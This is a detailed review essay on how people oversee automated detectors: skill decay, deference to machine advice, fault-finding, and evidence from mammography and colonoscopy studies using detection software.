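When a good detector raises no alarm, there is nearly always nothing to find, which gives operators a second reason to expect nothing. They can be told not to rely on the detector, but two experiments, neither involving a machine's advice, suggest that a general warning is a weak defence against a habit that usually gives the right answer. Fleck and Mitroff told people beforehand that tools would be rare and that they should avoid the habit of answering "absent", yet those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. Mackworth's warning about the danger zone also failed.

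*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on doctors using AI advice that support the same conclusion. Readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and also when it missed a cancer. In a separate trial, wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats these findings as preliminary because they come from single studies or from designs with weaknesses, such as simulated reading. The trial shows that training did not fully protect the physicians, but finding out whether it made them less vulnerable would require a comparison with untrained physicians given the same wrong advice.

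Some of this deference is not specific to machines. In a chest X-ray experiment cited in Shin's *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), physicians who received inaccurate advice did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague made no difference. The 40% gap includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, relative to what physicians could do alone, so it doesn't measure the harm of bad advice alone.

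Experience gives at most partial protection against missing rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested mammogram readers on the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% of them during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a session where it was common. Newly trained airport screeners also miss rare targets (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study in which the frequency of disease had no significant effect on readers' accuracy. That study took place in a laboratory, where readers know that their answers do not affect a patient, so it may have missed an effect that occurs in the clinic.

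### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguishes between users' habit of acting on a detector's alarms and their habit of relying on its silence. False alarms should weaken the first habit, and discovering that the detector misses things should weaken the second. If the two were independent, an owner could choose the alarm threshold according to which habit mattered more.

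There are two reasons to expect them to interact. If false alarms cut the search short, as Alberdi and colleagues argued, a detector that often gives false alarms may also leave its users less able to catch its misses. And when the owner in the example of 10,000 cases lowered the threshold until the detector caught 98% of real cases, only one alarm in 34 was real, and only about one silent case in 8,300 was real. An operator who adjusted sensibly to both figures would dismiss alarms more readily and search the silent cases less.

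Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, tested how a detector's threshold affects the people using it. Six radiologists in Japan read chest X-rays from 375 patients using computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspect areas on an image. Three were residents with four or five years' experience, and three were certified specialists with 10 to 23. They read every image first without the software and then with it set to one of two thresholds. A month later they repeated the process with the other threshold. The order of the thresholds was random, and nobody told the readers which one they had.

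The sensitive setting marked anything faintly suspicious, while the specific setting produced about half as many false marks when the researchers calibrated it on other images. The results below are for the hardest of the three findings to judge, shadows on the lung that might be nodules, masses or areas of infection. The d′ values come from applying the bell-curve formula to the published rates.

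| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive setting** | | | |
| Readers alone | 88.7% | 45.2% | 1.33 |
| Readers with software | 92.0% | 47.7% | 1.46 |
| Software alone | 97.1% | 61.0% | 1.62 |
| **Specific setting** | | | |
| Readers alone | 87.9% | 40.9% | 1.40 |
| Readers with software | 91.1% | 42.7% | 1.53 |
| Software alone | 92.8% | 45.3% | 1.58 |

Tomiyama and colleagues' main finding is that readers raised fewer false alarms with the specific setting than with the sensitive one (42.7% against 47.7%), without a significant loss of hits. They take this to suggest that the choice of threshold influences the reader. But most of the gap was there before the readers used the software. Reading alone, the same people had a false-alarm rate of 40.9% in the session with the specific setting and 45.2% in the session with the sensitive one. That accounts for 4.3 of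 the 5.1 percentage points, so the threshold itself can have made little difference to the readers' false alarms, even though the software's own rate changed by nearly 16 points between the settings.

With either setting, d′ rose by about 0.13. The gain could have come from the software or just from a second look, because readers always saw each image without the software first. Readers with the software did slightly worse than the software by itself. By the formula for combining independent evidence, a reader with a d′ of 1.33 and a machine with 1.62 could reach 2.1 together. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since both used the same image. But even with overlapping evidence, a pair that weights it properly should do at least as well as its stronger member. These pairs did worse, so the readers must have been giving the software's marks too little weight or the wrong weight.

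Readers sometimes failed to act on correct alarms for collapsed lung, where air has escaped into the space around the lung. The software marked all 29 cases at both settings, so every case that readers missed with its help had been correctly marked. They made 10 such misses in 174 readings at the sensitive setting and 4 at the specific one. More than five in six of the software's marks for this condition were correct, so false alarms are a poor explanation for the misses, unless the many false marks for lung shadows had made readers distrust the software in general.

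Readers also did not simply accept the absence of a mark. For fluid around the lung, the software at its specific setting wrongly marked 9 of the 256 images without fluid. Readers using it wrongly reported fluid in an average of 31 of those images, at least 22 of which the software had left unmarked. The study's design made this independence more likely, because readers judged each image alone before seeing the software's marks and so already had an opinion to defend. The result may not apply to readers who see the marks from the start.

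Residents and specialists seemed to react differently. When judging lung shadows, the residents found significantly more with either setting, while the specialists did so only with the specific one. Tomiyama and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have paid less attention to the software at the other setting because it marked so much. But the specialists' false alarms rose with both settings, which is hard to reconcile with their ignoring it. Each group had three people, so one unusual reader could produce either pattern.

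### From an afternoon's session to months of work

Experiments like these need many errors in a short time, and real work produces them too slowly. In Fleck and Mitroff's rarest condition, each person searched 1,000 pictures containing 20 tools. Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a reader would have to examine 5,000 to 7,000 women to encounter 20 cancers. At 100 images a day, even with only one image per woman, that would take 50 to 70 working days. If a detector marks 90% of the cancers, the reader would need ten times as long, or about two to three working years, to encounter 20 that it missed.

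Researchers shorten these experiments by making disease common in the sample. In Tomiyama and colleagues' experiment, 57% of the patients had something wrong with them. Comparisons between two settings of the same software can still be valid, but the hit rates and false-alarm rates do not predict those in a clinic where nearly everyone is healthy. The experiment also cannot show how readers behave once they are used to finding nothing.

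Experiments on complacency that use frequent machine errors probably also understate how far people relax with a machine that rarely fails. People who have caught a detector making two errors in an hour know that it needs checking. An operator whose detector last failed three weeks ago is closer to someone meeting a first failure, which Wickens, Clegg and colleagues set out to study. Each participant can experience only one first failure, so measuring its effect precisely takes many more participants than an experiment that averages over dozens of errors.

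Volunteers bias the results in the other direction. Students working for course credit have less reason to persist than a radiologist responsible for a patient, and they lack practice at recognising targets. Experiments with volunteers are most useful for showing that a cause has any effect, since the experimenter can change one thing, such as the share of images that contain a tool, and hold the rest constant. Measuring the size of the effect among professionals requires testing professionals, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe could do this only by inserting known cancers into the readers' ordinary work.

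## Simulator and training studies of fault-finding and skill loss

Researchers have studied fault-finding in plant simulators, technical schools and cockpits, and more recently among programmers. Experiments on vigilance and rare targets offer little evidence about how people find out why a detector is wrong, because they involve no malfunctions.

### What troubleshooting a detector requires

Troubleshooting begins with knowing what is normal. A security analyst who knows that alarms always drop at weekends will investigate if there are few alarms on a Tuesday, but not on a Sunday. Much of this knowledge is specific to one network or one clinic's patients, so it can't be taught in a general course.

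The analyst also needs to consider more than one explanation for an alarm. The pipeline operators at Marshall kept blaming a gap in the flow of oil, but a burst pipe may set off the same alarms. Someone who has thought of only one cause will take every new alarm as confirmation of it.

An analyst who has two or more explanations in mind can choose a test whose result depends on which one is true. Reading another fifty alarms from a suspect detector is seldom such a test, even though it feels like work on the problem.

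Choosing well depends on knowing how detectors fail. A detector can lose its input when a cable comes loose or a lens clouds over. A software update can change its threshold. The conditions around it can change, for instance when a clinic buys endoscopes that show colours differently. A case can also fall outside its coverage, such as a type of polyp missing from its training images. A detector that has lost its input gives no alerts, and it may also give none for a case outside its coverage, so an operator can mistake either fault for a sign that there is nothing to find.

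The last step is deciding whether to override the system, which depends on the consequences as well as on the diagnosis. An endoscopist can ignore a box on the screen without harm if the box is wrong. A control-room operator who shuts down a plant because the leak detector seems unreliable may lose a day's production, and one who waits for proof may let oil spill into a river.

### A night with half the alarms

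Suppose the detector from the 10,000-case example monitors a company's network. On an ordinary night it examines 10,000 connections, 50 of them hostile, and raises 443 alarms, 45 of them real. One morning the analyst finds only about 221 alarms.

Perhaps there were fewer attacks. Arithmetic rules this out as the whole explanation, because 398 of the usual alarms are false and would still have sounded if every attacker had taken the night off. For the total to halve, harmless traffic that resembles an attack must have dropped too, as it might on a public holiday. (A single noisy attack can set off hundreds of alarms, but then the earlier nights were the unusual ones.)

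A data source may have failed. If it carried half the connections, the detector never received them and caught only 22 or 23 of the 50 attacks.

Someone may instead have raised the threshold. If the detector's d′ stays at about 3.0, lowering the false-alarm rate from 4% to 1.8% also lowers the hit rate from 90% to about 82.5%. The detector then raises 221 alarms and still catches 41 attacks. So when alarms halve, about four more attacks than usual go undetected if the threshold moved, and more than twenty if the source failed.

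The analyst can tell the explanations apart by counting the records that arrived from each source and running the saved records of a normal night through the detector again.

| | Records received | Alarms when a normal night is run again | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter network | Some from every source, perhaps fewer in all | About 443 | 90% of however many there were |
| Dead data source | None from one source | About 443 | 22 or 23 of 50 |
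| Raised threshold | As usual | About 221 | 41 of 50 |

Rerunning the old records shows whether the detector has changed. If it hasn't, the count shows whether input is missing. The alarms that arrived are less useful, although an analyst who knows the detector well might notice that the weakest ones have disappeared, which would suggest that the threshold was raised.

Both checks can come out normal when something is wrong. Suppose an update changes the format of one source's records, so that they arrive but the detector cannot read them. The count looks right and the old records still set off their alarms, so the analyst concludes that it was a quiet night. A harmless imitation attack sent through each source would expose the fault. The analyst could then locate it by repeatedly halving the stages left to check. If a record passes through eight stages between the sensor and the screen,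 checking in the middle rules out four of them, and three checks find the faulty stage, while working through the stages in order could take seven.

Until the analyst knows why the alarms are missing, their absence is not evidence of safety. An attacker may have switched the source off, so the company should treat that part of the network as unmonitored and search it by hand. Lowering the threshold is the right repair if somebody has raised it, but it would recover nothing if the source is off.

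### Teaching people to find faults

Morris and Rouse (1985), in *Review and Evaluation of Empirical Research in Troubleshooting*, concluded that teaching the theoretical principles of how equipment works is not, by itself, an effective way to produce good troubleshooters. People also need instruction in how to use their knowledge of the system when it malfunctions.

In *Diagnosis of Plant Failures from a Control Panel* (1977), Shepherd, Marshall and colleagues compared three ways of training people to diagnose faults in a simulated chemical plant from its instrument panel. One group learned the theory of the plant, another learned rules for diagnosis, and the third only practised. All three did about equally well on faults they had already met. On new faults, the group that had learned the rules did better, while the group that had learned the theory did no better than the one that had only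 practised. A test limited to familiar faults would have missed the benefit of learning the rules.

Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive Task Analysis and Innovation of Training*, tested a course for technicians that combined a general troubleshooting strategy with a way of dividing a system into its functions, level by level. Technicians who took it solved twice as many malfunctions as traditionally trained technicians and needed less time, and the course itself was shorter. Because the course changed both the strategy and the description of the equipment, the result cannot show how much each contributed.

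A fixed procedure is useful for faults that its writer foresaw. If a feed fails every few months, an inexperienced analyst with a checklist will find the failed feed quickly. For the changed record format, the analyst needs the more general rule of following a known signal along the chain until it disappears. That rule requires some knowledge of the system, so theory still belongs in training, but its poor results are a reason to teach it through faults that people have to solve.

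Simulation may be able to give operators faults to practise on. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. They add that someone has to check, for each task, whether designed exercises cover the range of cases that routine work would have provided.

### How fast unused skills fade

Training solves the problem only if people still have the skill when a fault occurs. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled studies that tested people straight after training and again after a period without practice. Across 178 results, performance fell by an average of 0.95 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person fell to about the 17th percentile of scores from the end of training.

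Performance declined more on cognitive tasks, such as problem-solving and decision-making, than on physical ones, with losses of 1.15 and 0.75 standard deviations. Accuracy declined about three times as much as speed, at 1.00 against 0.32. An operator who has to work without the detector may therefore keep up the old pace while missing more cases, and a supervisor who counts only completed cases will not notice the decline.

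Arthur and colleagues' data are a poor guide to how long a skill lasts. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data. Half of the 178 results come from gaps in practice of one to seven days, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The average loss was 1.0 standard deviations both after one to seven days and after six to twelve months. Skills cannot really stay level for most of a year after such a drop, so the figures must partly reflect the different tasks that researchers chose for short and long gaps.

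*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis of skills with a physical component, drew on 1,344 results from 457 reports and treated time as continuous. Without use, people lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. If accuracy fades at a constant rate, the loss is roughly 10% a month. Gan and Gan assumed a 10% loss per period in their retraining example, so one of their periods would be about a month, although their measure of skill is not the same as a test score.

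The meta-analyses have conflicting results on how well people retain fixed sequences, such as a pilot's preflight checks. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained these better than open-ended tasks, contrary to their prediction. They suspected that the result was a sampling artifact, because their open-ended tasks were mostly cognitive. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* links fixed sequences to greater loss. A troubleshooting procedure is a fixed sequence, so a company that relies on one would be wise to keep it in writing rather than count on memory.

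Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost far less skill when they took the second test in the same place and way as the first. The difference of 1.13 standard deviations was the largest in their analysis, but only four results came from changed conditions. If the finding holds up, operators should practise unaided detection with the same screens and kinds of record they would have during a real failure.

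### Pilots without their automation

These studies mostly measured what happens when people stop doing a task altogether, whereas automation usually leaves people doing the task in a different way. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied the second situation with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates the route and follows it.

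Casner and colleagues based their prediction on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots had largely kept their skill at scanning instruments and handling the controls, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position had deteriorated.

The airline pilots showed a similar split. Only two of the 16 said that they ever practised with all the automation off. Even so, when the 16 flew the arrival that way, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their altitudes. Casner and colleagues judged these skills mostly intact.

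When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with partial automation (an automatic throttle and a display showing how to steer), but only 2 of 32 without either aid. Missed speeds and altitudes earlier in the flight had already led Casner and colleagues to wonder whether pilots fully understood the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot. If they didn't, they lacked knowledge of the equipment, which is a different problem from rusty flying skills.

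The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 still remembered how to tune the older radio equipment and reached the first beacon. After that, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot completed the route without such an error.

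The last part of the experiment most closely resembles a detector failure. The 747 has a system that monitors the instruments and alerts the crew to faults. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled its alerts and then introduced three faults.

| | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
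| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults without the alerts, but many did not carry out the separating test, which was to look at the working altimeter or heading indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who skipped this check on the altimeter strayed from their altitude. Seven of the 11 who did the check also strayed, so it was not enough on its own to keep pilots at their altitude.

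A correct diagnosis did not ensure the right response either. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots worked out the problem, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may be limited to a few familiar failures, which would fit the results from the simulated chemical plant.

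Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they could not show that anybody had got worse. Navigating by radio at an unfamiliar airport may always have been harder than holding a course by hand. The agreement with the 1971 study, which did test the same people before and after, makes a loss of skill more believable, although that study involved total disuse.

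Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner's team takes this as a sign that pilots lose their mental skills unless they follow the computer's work. The result could also mean that inattentive people perform worse in a simulator whatever their habits at work, and a single session with 16 volunteers cannot show which explanation is right.

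Studies with larger samples support the part about practice. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *The Relationship Between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, found that pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. Random selection helps because volunteers for a flying test may be unusually confident. But practice was not assigned at random, and pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do so more often.

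Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already require recent practice. A hospital applying the same standard to readers would consider how many cases they had recently read without the software, and would give less weight to their years in the profession.

### Losing track and losing skill

As Bainbridge noted, a person who takes over badly from a machine may only have lost track of events. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with varying levels of automation from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people who had relied on it heavily took longer to decide and had less situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what was going on and what it implied. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less situation awareness.

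Nobody loses an established skill within one experimental session, so skill loss cannot explain the slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working on the problem to watching a solution that was not their own. Mitchell and colleagues see the same danger in AI coding agents, whose users can become less involved with the code they are supposed to review.

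Losing track of events and losing skill need different remedies. An operator who has lost track needs time to catch up, or a job that requires following events throughout. An operator who has lost the skill will still struggle after catching up, so a second test at that point can help distinguish the two problems.

The distinction is imperfect because keeping track of the flight is itself a skill. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study lost their place on the route although no computer was navigating for them and they had every chance to follow the flight.

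Situation awareness also matters more in some detection tasks than in others. A radiologist starts afresh with each patient's X-ray, so missing earlier events is unlikely to explain a poor reading without the software. A security analyst who takes over in the middle of an attack, however, needs to know what the intruder has already done.

### Learning with an assistant

The pilots had learned to fly before automation took over most of the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who have help from the beginning. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to learn it. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and a random half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

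The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and chance would produce one that large about 1% of the time. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it did not.

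The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Of all the questions, these were the most like overseeing a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to practice, since programmers without the assistant ran into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves. They had not planned this comparison before the study, so it needs repeating.

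How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz. Four others, who repeatedly had it find or check for errors in their code, averaged 24% and were the slowest group. Since people chose their own approach, the difference may only reflect weaker programmers relying on the assistant more. Only an experiment that assigns people to one approach or the other could show that asking about concepts protects learning.

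The experiment measures how much people learned in an hour, not the loss of an established skill, and the quiz came too soon to show what they would remember a month later. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the term "never-skilling" for a novice who never becomes competent, as opposed to an expert who gets worse. But the participants were novices only with Trio. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and at every level of experience those without the assistant scored higher on average. An experienced analyst learning a new detection system could be in the same position.

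Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### From cockpits and code to detectors

The findings on diagnosis carry over best to the oversight of detection systems. Working out why a network detector has stopped raising alerts resembles working out why two altimeters disagree, because both require a person to doubt a display, think of possible causes and look elsewhere for evidence. There is good reason to expect that this ability fades when people seldom use it, and that drills on a few known faults do little to protect it.

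The pilots' success at noticing faults probably doesn't carry over to endoscopists using polyp-detection software. A faulty altimeter's reading conflicts with other instruments the pilot can see, and a stall warning follows a mistake within seconds. When the software misses a polyp, nothing else on the screen contradicts it, so an endoscopist may never notice that there is a fault to diagnose.

It is less clear how well people retain the skill of recognising a tumour or a polyp. Pilots' instrument scanning held up well after years of little practice, and reading images may be just as deeply ingrained. But accuracy tends to fade faster than speed, and a reader's hit rate is a measure of accuracy. Arthur and colleagues did not focus on perceptual skills and suggested studying their decay separately. Operators who use a detector still look at images every day, so rates of loss measured after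 complete disuse may be too high for them.

Casner and colleagues' reassuring result about hand-flying assumes that pilots mastered the skill in the first place, and they warn that less emphasis on it in training could invalidate the finding. Bainbridge's concern about later generations applies here too, since radiologists and endoscopists who train with detection software from their first day may never master detection without it.

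## Clinical studies of doctors who work with detection aids

Hospitals need to know how many cases a doctor finds with detection software, and how many the same doctor would find without it after months of use. A trial that tests doctors only with the software can show that they do well with it, but doesn't measure how well they would later do alone. Researchers have studied aided detection in more than half a million women in breast screening. There is much less evidence on unaided detection, and the debate about it largely concerns 19 Polish endoscopists. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied them before and after their clinics introduced computer-aided detection (CADe).

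### Fewer readings in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or a system in which software first gave each examination a risk score. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the images, and the software also marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every examination.

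Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and that the reading workload was 44% lower with the software. If each woman in the control group had two readings, those in the AI group had about 1.1 on average.

The trial's final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The protocol allowed the rate to be up to 20% higher with the software, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. The result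 shows that cutting the readings by almost half did not make interval cancers much more common. The researchers acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that the trial was too small to show a reduction.

The hit rate was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The bell-curve formula gives a d′ of about 3.0 with the software and 2.8 without, so the extra cancers found with the software did not come simply from recalling more women.

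However, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round would presumably have found some of the remaining extra cancers, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). The hit rates cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because a cancer counts as missed only if it surfaces before the next round. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The analyses also did not compare radiologists' unaided reading before and after they had worked with the software.

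### When German radiologists overruled the software

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, gives more detail on how radiologists responded to the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. Radiologists could choose whether to use the software for each examination, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it.

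The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If the radiologist judged one of these harmless, the software displayed an alert showing the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. With the safety net, radiologists judge the images before they see the software's mark, which is the order Strigini and colleagues preferred, but they see the normal tag before they start reading.

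| AI-supported examinations | Number | Recalls | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted a safety-net alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |
| Tagged normal, but a radiologist sent it to the conference | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |
| All | 260,739 | 11,603 | 1,679 | 6.9 |

Radiologists rejected just over half of the 2,233 alerts they saw. When a radiologist rejected an alert, the woman had no further tests unless the other radiologist was suspicious, so the study cannot show how many cancers were missed this way. When radiologists overruled a normal tag and recalled the woman, they found one cancer for every 95 recalls.

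After statistical adjustment, detection was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, and recalls were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). The adjustment widened the gap in detection considerably, from raw rates of 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists used the software more for examinations it had tagged as normal, so the AI-supported group contained fewer suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists read the images.

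The safety net's results provide a rough check on the adjusted gain of 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Accepted alerts led to the detection of 204 cancers, a similar rate of 0.8 per 1,000, although the other radiologist would have caught some of them anyway. About 0.6 of the adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

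Unlike in MASAI, the software did not reduce the number of readings, but radiologists spent less time on examinations it had tagged normal. They took a median of 16 seconds over an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds over one with no tag and 99 seconds over one with a safety-net alert. Examinations tagged normal are probably easier to read, and the study did not time readers without the software, so the tag may not explain all of the difference.

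The tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI support (0.13 per 1,000), but 25 in 107,164 when neither of them could see the tag (0.23 per 1,000). Chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 20, and these raw counts are not adjusted for who read the images. The AI-supported radiologists also recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which is hard to reconcile with simple neglect.

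Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. Cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15% lower. This would eliminate more than half of the readings, but it would also remove the radiologists who might notice if the software began tagging cancers as normal.

### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine practice

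The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Randomised trials generally report that CADe raises the ADR. An analysis of 20 trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found an average gain of 8.1 percentage points. A Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, reported an ADR of 59.1% with CADe and 46.6% without.

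In routine practice, the gain in adenoma detection rate (ADR) from computer-aided detection (CADe) often disappears. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that found no significant difference, and a busy centre where the ADR fell after it introduced CADe. In another study, endoscopists who could choose whether to use CADe switched it on in only 52% of colonoscopies, and the ADR did not improve.

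Low use of the software can explain part of the gap between results in trials and in routine practice. Endoscopists in a trial also know that someone is counting the adenomas they find, and they can see whether the software is on, so they may try harder when it is. But studies of routine practice often compare different patients or different years, which could hide a real benefit.

A higher ADR may also matter less than it seems. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two randomised trials in people whose stool tests had shown blood. CADe helped endoscopists find more small growths, but not more of the advanced adenomas most closely linked to future cancer. In 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommended CADe only weakly, citing its uncertain effect on cancer and the extra follow-up colonoscopies it leads to.

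### Unaided detection in Poland

The four Polish centres in Budzyń and colleagues' study introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial called ACCEPT. The system switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so endoscopists continued to do many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the centres introduced CADe. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give staff time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

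| | Colonoscopies | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Before CADe | 795 | 28.4% |
| After CADe arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After CADe arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The main comparison covers the 1,443 unaided colonoscopies in the first two rows. The ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and chance alone would produce a fall this large less than 1% of the time. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. From a starting rate of 28.4%, the odds ratio's interval corresponds to a fall to between about 26%, which would be modest, and about 17%.

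The missing adenomas were mostly the less dangerous kind. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), and eight cancers compared with six. There were too few of either to rule out a rise or a fall.

The ADR also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients. The five women account for two-thirds of that shortfall, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

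### What else changed that winter

Workload increased at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues counted 795 colonoscopies in the three months before CADe was introduced and 1,382 in the three months after. Busier endoscopists may inspect the bowel more quickly and miss more. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the endoscope out, so they could not check whether inspections became quicker.

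The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the ADR, because endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised it. The statistical model adjusted for both changes, but it divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. It also could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was missing from the records of 37% of patients. Patients from a waiting list may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas than others of the same age and sex.

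Season is harder to rule out as an explanation. The study compared autumn with winter in a single year and did not check whether detection also fell at similar clinics without CADe. Keeping the periods short reduced the effect of long-term trends but made it impossible to compare the same months across years.

Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Consistent with this, the ADR fell most at the two centres where it had been highest before CADe. But regression should also have raised the ADR at the weaker centres, and the ADR fell at all four. Regression may explain why the ADR fell further at some centres than at others, but not the overall decline.

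The ADR for colonoscopies with CADe switched on was 25.3%. It would have been about 36% if CADe had added the usual eight points and nothing else had changed. A change in patients or workload would have lowered detection whether the system was on or off. A decline in the endoscopists' own searching would have done the same if CADe made up for only part of it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

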